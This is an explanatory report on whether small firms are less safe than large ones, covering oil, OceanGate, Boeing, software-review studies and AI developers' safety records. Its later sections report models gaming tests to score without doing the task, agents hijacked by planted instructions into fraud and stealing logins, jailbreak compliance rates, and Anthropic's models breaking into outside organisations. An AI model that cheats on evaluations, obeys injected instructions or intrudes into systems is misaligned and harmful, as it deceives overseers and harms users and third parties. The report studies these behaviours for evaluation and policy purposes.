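Small firms may pollute more per well and still be unable to cause the largest disasters. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused the worst oil spill in American waters. More than 3 million barrels of oil escaped, and the disaster cost BP over $60 billion, which it was able to pay. A Texas producer with $1 million in revenue could not have drilled that well.

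### OceanGate and Boeing

In American aviation, small charter operators have more accidents per hour flown than the major airlines, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. But charter pilots often fly smaller aircraft into remote airstrips under less demanding rules. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to bring commuter planes with 10 to 30 seats under the major airlines' rules. It is hard to separate the effect of a firm's size from that of the rules it works under using accident rates alone. Two closely investigated disasters show more clearly how size and oversight interact.

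OceanGate was a small American company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023 its submersible, the Titan, imploded on the way down and killed all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the founder and chief executive. In an August 2025 report, Coast Guard investigators concluded that the deaths were preventable. They blamed inadequate design, testing and maintenance, and a workplace culture in which managers used the threat of dismissal to silence concerns.

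The Titan's hull was made largely of carbon fibre, which had no long record of use in repeated deep dives. Most builders of deep-diving submersibles ask a classification society, an independent body of engineers, to review the design, attend the tests and inspect the vessel regularly. Rush refused, saying outside review would slow innovation. OceanGate also called its customers "mission specialists", which helped it avoid the rules for passenger vessels.

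In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, listed safety defects in a written report, and the company fired him. Two months later dozens of specialists signed a letter warning that Rush's experimental approach could end in catastrophe. After a dive in 2022, people heard a loud bang from the hull, and the hull's sensors recorded a change in how it behaved under pressure. OceanGate didn't investigate this properly and continued to dive.

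Lochridge, whose warning came five years before the implosion, had taken his complaint to OSHA, which also handles reports from whistleblowers. OceanGate sued him, and he dropped the complaint later in 2018 while the agency was still investigating. The Coast Guard investigators called OSHA's slow handling of the case a missed opportunity for the government to intervene early.

OceanGate's size helps explain why nobody inside could stop Rush. He ran the company, decided which risks to accept and often piloted the Titan himself. By 2023 the company was short of money and had lost many of its experienced staff. The case also suggests that having an owner on the premises does not always make a workplace safer. Rush had his company, reputation and life at stake, but this did not make him careful, because he believed the Titan was safe.

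But other small companies accepted outside review. Triton Submarines, also a small American builder, had a classification society certify a submersible that can reach the deepest point in the ocean. So OceanGate chose to go without an independent check, as the law allowed, and that choice explains more about the accident than the company's size does.

Boeing had far more money and staff, and a regulator had to approve its designs. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

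The FAA had delegated much of the work of checking the aircraft to Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf. In September 2020, investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the authorised employees knew about the test but didn't tell the FAA.

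In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model and had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. That gave managers a reason to play down anything new about how the aircraft flew.

Boeing's size explains part of this. The company had thousands of engineers, so different people knew about the single sensor, the software's power and the pilot's slow reaction, and few of them could see what those facts meant together. In a small team, one engineer might have known all three, but a small team could not have built an airliner. Boeing had about $100 billion in revenue in 2018, and the crashes later cost it more than $20 billion. That financial risk didn't make the company careful enough, because too few of the people in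 charge expected an accident.

The FAA could have prevented the second crash. Weeks after the first, its staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, happened about three months after that estimate. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months until Boeing had changed the design.

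Independent checking failed at both companies. OceanGate avoided it because no authority required it, while Boeing did much of the checking itself on behalf of a regulator that had full power to require outside review. A rule requiring such review would have made a much bigger difference at OceanGate than at Boeing, which needed a regulator with enough staff and independence to test the company's claims.

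Delegation doesn't always end in disaster. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, including years in which American airlines had very few fatal crashes. Nor can we tell from two disasters, both famous because they went so badly, whether small or large companies have more of them. They do show that a failure can do more damage when a product is widely used. The Titan could carry five people, while airlines were flying nearly 400 of the MAX aircraft by the time of the second crash.

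### From common accidents to rare ones

Records of workplace deaths and abandoned wells are useful because these events are common enough to count, but rare disasters may have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. Preventing falls and burns required different work from preventing an explosion, so the company could improve at one while neglecting the other. An AI developer could likewise mistake a low rate of minor incidents for evidence that it is safe from a major one.

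The Texas wells are a closer match for AI than the workplace deaths, because the victims are mostly outsiders. An owner who works beside a dangerous machine shares the danger with the staff, but a producer who pollutes a neighbour's water, or a developer whose model helps a stranger commit a crime, mostly endangers other people. Boomhower's results therefore make it more likely that small AI developers with few assets take too little care. They are less informative about a well-funded startup, which has substantial assets to lose.

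The older records are less useful as a guide to how much harm small AI developers could do, because physical limits restrict the damage a small firm can cause in those industries. Boomhower estimated that an average orphan well causes about $120,000 in damage, but cautioned that the figure depends on many strong assumptions. By that estimate, a small producer that abandoned ten wells would cause about $1.2 million in damage, less than 0.01% of the $50 billion or more that Deepwater Horizon cost. A small AI developer has no such fixed limit if it can obtain a powerful model trained by someone else.

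For the same reason, the five-to-one ratio for orphan wells doesn't belong in a formula for AI accidents. It measures how often firms in one state abandoned wells when many of them could escape the cleanup bill through bankruptcy. It supports the claim that small developers may be several times as careless as large ones in some conditions, but the data on workplace deaths suggest that the ratio can also be close to one after adjusting for workplace size.

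AI's own accident record would take a long time to become informative. Suppose 100 small developers worked for ten years without a serious accident. By a standard statistical rule, if no accident happens in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that the chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. With each of the 1,000 developer-years as a trial, that limit is 0.3% a year for each developer. At that rate, the 100 developers would cause a serious accident about once every three years.

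## What software research says about team size and review

Writing software is closer to an AI developer's daily work than logging or drilling for oil, and defects are common enough that researchers have counted them in different teams' code. These counts help show whether small teams make more mistakes or only catch fewer. Most of the researchers compared parts of one large product rather than small companies with large ones, so their results are only indirect evidence about a firm of six people.

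### Many people on the same code

Several thousand engineers worked on Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili examined Vista's 3,404 components, totalling more than 50 million lines of code, and recorded the failures in each during the first six months after release. They used eight measures to describe the organisation behind each component, including how many engineers had edited the component, how often they had edited it, how many of them had since left, and whether one manager's staff had made more than three-quarters of the edits.

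Nagappan and colleagues used two-thirds of the components to build a statistical model that estimates how likely a component is to fail, and tested it on the remaining third. They repeated this with 50 random splits and got similar results each time. They then compared the organisational measures with five more traditional ways of predicting failures.

| Basis of the prediction | Share of flagged components that were failure-prone | Share of failure-prone components flagged |
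|---|---|---|
| Organisation behind the component | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies on other components | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational measures did best in both columns. The comparison slightly overstates their advantage, because they include the number of edits, which also measures how much the code changed.

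One likely reason for the result is that it is hard to keep many people informed. A group of *n* engineers contains *n(n − 1)/2* pairs who may need to talk to each other, so six engineers form 15 pairs. Components that Vista inherited from earlier versions of Windows had an average of 31 engineers each, who form 465 pairs. Only two of those 31 had worked on the same component for the previous release.

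The model combined all eight measures, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the number of engineers matters by itself. Nagappan and colleagues also estimated that their method requires a team of at least about 30 engineers with three levels of hierarchy, which a startup of six doesn't have.

Unclear responsibility for code may be part of the problem. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues found more failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7 components with many minor contributors, meaning people who each made less than 5% of the changes. According to Wilson's review of the same title (2011), the number of minor contributors correlated more strongly with Vista's defects than any other measure Microsoft collected. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (2010), Gall, Devanbu and colleagues also found a relationship between ownership and failures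 in the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser, though its strength varied. But when Foucault and colleagues repeated the analysis on open-source software, they came to doubt that ownership affects quality in general.

Security flaws are also more common in widely shared code. Programmers often cite Linus's Law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which implies that more developers should make a program safer. *Secure open source collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) tested this on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Meneely and Williams (2010) repeated the test on the programming language PHP and on Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The table shows updated figures from Meneely's dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011).

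| Project | Developers | Share of files with a known vulnerability | Average developers per vulnerable file | Average developers per other file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 557 | 3% | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| PHP | 84 | 6% | 6 | 1 |
| Wireshark | 19 | 3% | 6 | 3 |

In the kernel, 44.4% of the files that nine or more developers had changed contained a vulnerability, compared with 2.9% of the rest. However, only 9.5% of all vulnerable files had been changed by that many developers.

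The pattern appeared even in Wireshark, which had only 19 developers. The kernel had 29 times as many developers but about the same share of vulnerable files. These figures suggest that how many people work on each piece of code may matter more than how many work on the whole project. But three projects are too few to settle the question, especially since people probably search the kernel harder for flaws.

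None of these results proves that extra people cause failures. The kernel's vulnerable files had also gone through more rounds of changes, an average of 14.2 compared with 4.0 for the others. A file that is central to a system attracts more developers, changes and attackers, so it could have more known vulnerabilities even if every developer were equally careful. Testing whether team size is the cause would require randomly assigning similar work to large and small teams, which companies rarely do with real products.

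If the cause is poor coordination, small developers should make fewer such mistakes in the code they write. But a team of five that fine-tunes an open-weight model also runs a lot of software written by other people, and inherits any defects in it.

### Whether anyone reviews the work

In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which are used for graphics and image analysis. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component during the six months after release, and adjusted for factors such as the component's size and earlier defects.

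The share of a component's changes that had been reviewed only weakly predicted its quality. Components with less review tended to have more defects, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In one version of Qt, 18% of the components with complete review had a defect, compared with 23% of the others. This difference could be due to chance.

What reviewers did mattered more. Among components with complete review, those with many undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases with enough data to test. For one version of Qt, the statistical model predicted up to five extra defects in components where at least 84% of changes were approved only by their own author. In another version, components had more defects when reviewers approved many changes faster than 200 lines an hour.

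These predictions look more alarming than they should because McIntosh and colleagues rounded any fraction of a defect up to a whole one, so a prediction of one defect could mean much less than one. Approval by the author alone was a significant predictor in only one release. But a longer version of the work, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* by McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015), also links quality to the reviewers' expertise, which makes sense if reviewers need to understand a change to find its flaws.

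McIntosh and colleagues found that minor contributors were associated with more defects in every model they built, even after they accounted for review. Large teams and teams without reviewers may therefore have different weaknesses. A large team introduces more errors when many people change code they barely know, while a team without reviewers catches fewer of its errors.

A fairly small project can review its work thoroughly. ITK had 41 authors, and 98% of its changes went through review, about the same share as in Qt, which had more than 400 authors. VTK, with 55 authors, reviewed only 39%. Project policy probably explains more of this difference than team size. But review requires at least two people who understand the work. A lone developer has to approve her own changes, and in a team of three, the only colleague who understands the training code may be away.

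These results make it plausible that small developers without a second qualified person let more errors through than large labs do, but they don't measure how many more.

Code review also catches only some of an AI developer's mistakes. A second person could have found the open internet connection at Irregular by reading the configuration or trying the connection. But a trained model's abilities depend on billions of numbers that no reviewer can read. A team could write flawless code and still train a model that helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers. The researchers who studied Vista and Linux counted failures in code people wrote, so their results give no error rate for trained models. A developer has to test the model itself for dangerous behaviour, which takes different skills from reviewing code.

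### What startups put off

For *Software Development in Startup Companies* (2016), Giardino, Paternoster and colleagues interviewed people at 13 startups. They found that the companies prioritized releasing a product as quickly as possible and learning whether anyone wanted it. To save time, the startups used informal methods and put off much of the documenting and structuring of their code. Such shortcuts create extra work later, which programmers call technical debt. The startups had to do some of this work before they could grow, because new features became harder to add.

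Releasing a product with little testing can be a sensible choice for a startup. Many startups' first products fail, and a founder who spends three months testing a product that nobody wants has wasted the time. If a shopping app crashes, she can fix it the next day. Releasing an open-weight model with little testing is much riskier, because its developer can't withdraw it.

Startups appear to neglect testing more than other work. For *Exploration of Technical Debt in Start-ups*, Klotins, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues (2018) surveyed 86 startups and found the most technical debt in testing, despite attempts to automate it. They also found that larger teams had more trouble controlling technical debt.

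Neither study compared startups with large companies, which also take shortcuts. The answers also came from people describing their own companies, and some may not have known what they had missed. So there is good reason to think that startups often skip tests, but no basis for a numerical comparison with large companies.

### Breaches at small and large firms

How firms of different sizes compare on security breaches depends on what is counted. The Cyentia Institute, which analyses security data, estimated in its *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) that about one in four of America's thousand largest companies has a breach or similar incident each year. The chance is far lower for a small business. A large company has more computers to attack, more employees to trick and more data worth stealing.

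A small firm tends to lose a larger share of its revenue in each incident. Cyentia estimated that a typical incident costs a company with $100 billion in revenue about $292,000, or 0.0003% of its revenue. A shop with revenue of $100,000 would lose about $24,000, or 24%, and may have to close.

A higher chance of a breach per firm doesn't show that large firms are less careful. Suppose a company with 50,000 employees has a 25% chance of a breach each year and a company with 50 employees has a 1% chance. A thousand of the small companies would employ as many people as the large one but would average ten breaches a year instead of 0.25, or 40 times as many per employee.

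Comparing real firms is harder because Cyentia relies on publicly known incidents, and a break-in at a small firm rarely makes the news. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, in 88% of breaches at small and medium-sized organisations and 39% at large ones. These percentages are shares of the breaches in each group, so they don't show how likely a firm of either size was to be breached.

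A founder can use the loss relative to revenue to judge whether her company would survive a breach, but it is a poor measure of the danger to everyone else. If a thief copied the parameters of a model that could help design a weapon, the harm to the public wouldn't depend on the developer's sales. Such a model might also attract far more capable attackers than most small companies face, so the average breach rate for small businesses could greatly understate its developer's risk of a breach.

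### More code than people can read

AI tools now write much of the code at some companies, so headcount is a poorer guide to how much code a team produces. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company with several hundred engineers asked them to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

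The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-written. The researchers also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. By this stricter method, AI increased output by about 46%. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact effect is uncertain.

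Total output grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The table applies the study's percentages to this growth, starting from 100 pull requests.

| Pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39 | 65 |
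| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. Much of the human review was also minimal. People approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, and the share with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%.

The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These results are reassuring, given the link between undiscussed changes and defects in Qt and ITK. The automated reviewers may have caught errors that people used to catch.

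However, reversals are a crude measure because a security hole may go unnoticed for years and a rare failure may not have happened yet. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such defects and incidents. Even at a steady error rate, accidents can increase as output grows. In their estimates, reversals per developer rose 1.4 times because total output per developer rose 1.8 times.

The company was also unusually well placed to adopt AI because it had many new projects and no limit on its budget for AI tools. Developers gained much less when working on older code. A startup's code is mostly new, so its output might rise similarly, but it has fewer people to do the extra review.

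### Five people and many agents

A startup of five people can use coding agents to produce as much code as a much larger team, but it still has only five people to read it. For illustration, if each person reviews code for two hours a day at 200 lines an hour, the limit in the study of Qt, the team can read 2,000 lines a day. If their agents submit 200 changes a day of 61 lines each, the median size at the company above in April 2026, they produce 12,200 lines, of which the team can read about one in six.

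A large lab has the same problem if it runs as many agents per employee. But it can assign someone to review code full time, and is more likely to have a second expert on each part of the system. In a team of five, the person who gave an agent its task will often be the only one who approves the result. Although she didn't write the code, she may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task if it came from her instructions.

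Automated reviewers can help, but they may miss the same flaws as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both use the same underlying model. Suppose some code contains 100 flaws and each of two automated reviewers catches half of them. If the reviewers miss flaws independently, 25 get through. If they miss the same flaws, 50 get through, as many as with one reviewer.

It is also unclear how the research on ownership applies to agents. If one engineer directs twenty agents editing the same file, the file has one human owner, which should help. But each agent may have as little information about the file's history as a minor contributor. The studies of Vista and Linux didn't include such teams, so they can't show which of these matters more.

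He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how closely, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. A small AI developer might always require a second person to review changes that affect an agent's internet access, the security of the model's parameters or the tests before a release. If these made up 5% of the 200 changes in the example, a colleague could read them all in about three hours a day. However, they are hard to recognise, because a change that looks like routine maintenance could also open an internet connection.

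## What small and large AI developers do about safety

Several organisations now compare the safety work that AI companies make public, which is more direct evidence than studies of Windows or Linux. The large labs do better on average, but some very rich companies have poor records. The companies also differ in country, age and openness, so size may not explain the large labs' better results. Most of these comparisons cover companies that train very capable models and leave out small teams that fine-tune someone else's.

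### Nine companies on the same measures

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. FLI collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas the experts knew best, from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and FLI averaged the grades. The table shows the overall scores and some of the evidence behind them.

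| Company | Score | Published safety framework | Reported testing for biological and hacking risks | Outside testing before release | Whistleblower policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly disclosed |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly disclosed |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | No | No | None published |
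| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No survey answer | None published |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | No survey answer | None published |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No survey answer | None published |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No | No survey answer | None published |

Of the nine developers scored, probably only Z.ai and DeepSeek, both Chinese, and the French company Mistral are small by revenue, and Mistral is growing fast and may not stay small for long. These three average 0.56, and the other six average 1.63. But scores among the six range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread nearly twice the gap between the two averages.

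The grades partly measure openness. One indicator is whether a company answered FLI's survey, and four of the nine didn't. Another is whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence that FLI organised in October 2025. FLI acknowledges that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one, or check whether companies' claims are true. It also couldn't assess what companies spend on protecting their models' parameters, because they rarely disclose it. A startup with excellent security that published nothing would therefore get a poor grade.

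A good grade also doesn't mean that a company has avoided accidents. When FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, Anthropic's models had already broken into outside organisations, but Anthropic didn't know. The scores are evidence of how much safety work a company can show, and the missing error rates can't be worked out from them.

### Promises on paper

The number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Many of these companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies that had kept the promise and six that hadn't.

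Seven of those 18 were probably small developers by revenue. Two of them, Magic and Cohere, published a framework, while 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) did not. All ten large companies published one. The remaining one of the 18, a government-backed research institute in Abu Dhabi, did not. IBM and Samsung also signed but are not among the 18, so the large companies' record may be slightly worse than it looks. Alibaba, another rich company, never signed.

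A shortage of money only partly explains the gap between two out of seven and ten out of ten. Writing a framework is cheap compared with training a model, and Magic, which builds coding models, published one in 2024 when it had only about two dozen staff. Keeping the promises costs more, so Magic committed to introducing full tests for dangerous capabilities only if its models scored above a set level on a public coding test. This spares a small developer the expense of fully testing a weak model, but it could fail if a model became dangerous in biology before it became good at coding.

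Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria that they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. Of the smaller developers, Magic scored 11% and Cohere 8%, the lowest of the 12. But the chipmaker Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, scored only 16%, and the large South Korean internet company Naver scored 10%. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so even Anthropic and OpenAI could improve a great deal by adopting what others have already published.

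These scores measure what a company commits to in writing, and Cohere lost some points over a disagreement about which risks matter. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, left out the risk of AI systems acting on their own because it considered research on that risk immature. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophes. G42, an Emirati technology group, came third, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

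A company can also publish a framework and then ignore it. xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised. Its draft framework had contained specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in hacking tests, but xAI removed them from the final version. FLI's reviewers found that xAI's procedures did not link breaching a threshold to a decision about release. Mistral has no framework and broke its promise to publish thresholds.

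### Testing before release

Large labs' tests for dangerous capabilities can require a lot of expert time. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get the model to help with known weapons. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers on laboratory problems with those of PhD scientists. Such tests can change what a company releases. Meta couldn't rule out that its Muse Spark model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it added safeguards until it judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

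A small developer might be unable to afford a panel of biologists, but it could run publicly available tests. xAI relied mainly on these for Grok 4.1, including multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and hacking exercises. FLI found no such risk assessment in the documentation for DeepSeek's V4, Mistral Large 3 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on a test of its ability to find vulnerabilities in real software, but it presented the result as an achievement and didn't discuss the danger. Cost doesn't explain the omission, because Z.ai had already paid for the test.

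Even a large laboratory can't always get an outside evaluation. OpenAI named at least eight organisations that examined GPT-5.5 or had early access to it, including the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. One of them, METR, chose not to evaluate the model directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. An unknown startup may wait much longer for an evaluation. Z.ai told FLI that it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

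The outside tests are also only partly independent. OpenAI decides which of the testers' findings go into its published documentation, and Google DeepMind pays its testers, though it says payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after staff across the company had started using the model, so it offered little protection against accidents during that early use.

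Developers of open-weight models need to test what happens after someone else changes the model. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss by fine-tuning a version for biology and hacking to estimate the most harm others could do by modifying it. Removing dangerous knowledge after training gives weak protection. Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse the removal by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to give longer-lasting protection. EleutherAI, a small non-profit, worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on one of the main studies of filtering, so useful safety research doesn't always need a large lab's budget.

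### Counting safety staff

Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people, though she called the estimate behind her column rough. Any such estimate depends on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests improves both safety and the product, and someone who secures the company's servers may not be counted.

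FLI asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai answered "10+", but the work it described was immediate product safety, such as building filters and preventing users from getting around safeguards. A large lab might not count those people as safety researchers.

Even accurate figures for the share of staff who work on safety could mislead. Suppose a startup has three safety staff among 30 employees and a large lab has 200 among 5,000. The startup's share is 10% and the lab's is only 4%, but three people can't be experts in biology, hacking and deceptive behaviour while also responding to alarms at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees.

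Z.ai told FLI that it has an emergency plan with staff on duty around the clock, has held a live drill, and can withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. It also reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI answered that it had no such policy. The smaller company looks better on these measures, though nobody outside it has checked its answers. Z.ai also hasn't published a framework that defines unacceptable risk, and it can't withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

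### Channels for objections

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblower policies, according to FLI. A good policy lets staff report anonymously and applies to breaches of the company's own safety framework. But even the leading companies scored close to zero on checking that their whistleblowing systems work. FLI's reviewers also found that several companies' conduct didn't match their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. In October 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #190* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers without a good explanation. The lack of a good explanation could discourage other staff from raising concerns, though the firings don't show that the three researchers had raised any.

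An anonymous reporting channel would do little to protect staff in a team of six, where everyone would guess who had complained. The lack of an internal reporting policy at a tiny startup is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than it would be at Meta. Staff at a small developer need someone outside the company to tell. David Lochridge took his warnings about OceanGate to a regulator, but the regulator was too slow to act on them.

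### Startups with money and a short public record

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI have each raised at least $2 billion, but neither FLI nor Stelling and colleagues graded any of them. The three companies' statements about safety mostly describe what they intend to do.

Safe Superintelligence promised at its founding in 2024 to keep its safety work ahead of its models' capabilities, and said its business model would protect that work from short-term commercial pressure. It had no product in July 2026, so it had no released model to document. Outsiders can't tell from this promise how the company tests the systems it uses internally or who can stop a training run. A company without a product can still pose a risk, since the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during internal research and testing.

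Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, said in 2025 that it would prevent misuse of its models and share code and data with outside safety researchers. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on the company's computers. Preventing misuse of Tinker therefore depends largely on how the company chooses customers and whether it notices when one of them is training a model to do something dangerous.

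Reflection AI plans to release powerful open-weight models, and said when it raised money in 2025 that it would evaluate their risks first. Thezvi's newsletter lists a plan by Nvidia to buy the company. Nvidia's framework scored 16%. If the purchase goes ahead, Reflection will become part of a very large company, perhaps with the same staff and habits as before.

Mistral has released many models, so it has had more opportunities to publish its safety work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it the lowest score of any company they assessed and wrote that its leaders consistently play down the risks from advanced AI. But Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most powerful models to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. So it may have a framework that the public hasn't seen.

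Careful companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security private, but much less reason to hide that they tested a released model for dangerous capabilities. They could easily publish a summary, and customers would probably find it reassuring. Mistral's silence about testing is therefore some evidence that it did little. Safe Superintelligence hasn't had the same occasion to publish, so its silence is weaker evidence.

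### How the models behave

Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's cooperation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three of DeepSeek's models this way in 2025 and compared them with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one test, CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing an ordinary task. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running the American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole users' login details.

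CAISI also made openly harmful requests, using a common technique for getting around safeguards. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. CAISI is part of the US government, which regards Chinese AI as a rival, but biased scoring probably doesn't explain a difference this large. The models are now old, though, and CAISI's evaluation of a later open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, concentrated on ability and political censorship.

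iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes more recent results from Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models. Gray Swan compared models on 17 tests, one of which measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without completing the task. OpenAI's best model did this 0.8% of the time, and two of Anthropic's did it 4.1% of the time. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were Nvidia's, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time.

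The order changed when Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could hijack a model within 15 attempts. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's best model and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight Nvidia model. Google was close to the worst on one test and the best on another, though with different models. Among the companies tested, size is a poor guide to how a company's models behave. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself, but it has worked for OpenAI and developed tests with Nvidia, so it isn't entirely independent of the companies it ranks.

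### Two open databases

The best evidence about small firms' security comes from their mistakes. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular, researchers at the security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public web addresses. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems, and a visitor could have taken full control of the database. Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak said DeepSeek closed it less than an hour after Wiz told the company. He thought it had been so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

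A year later, Wiz found a similar hole in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook didn't train models, so it wasn't a small developer in the sense used here, but it shows what can happen when a tiny team relies on AI to write its code. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said he didn't write any of the code himself. The website contained a key to its database. That is normal for the database service it used, provided the owner switches on rules that limit what each visitor can see, but nobody had switched them on.

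Anyone could therefore change posts and read private messages, 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million of the agents' access keys. Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January 2026. Moltbook fixed the first tables within two hours, but Wiz found more problems, and Moltbook made the last fix about three hours after Wiz's first message. A second programmer who knew the database service could have prevented the exposure by checking one setting.

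Large companies make the same kind of mistake. In 2023 Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had shared a link that exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft disabled the link within two days, but it had existed for almost three years. An outsider found the problem in all three cases. The two small firms fixed theirs faster once they knew, perhaps because fewer people had to approve the change. Three cases are too few to show whether small or large companies make such mistakes more often, and all three come from one security company that chooses where to look.

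### Explanations other than size

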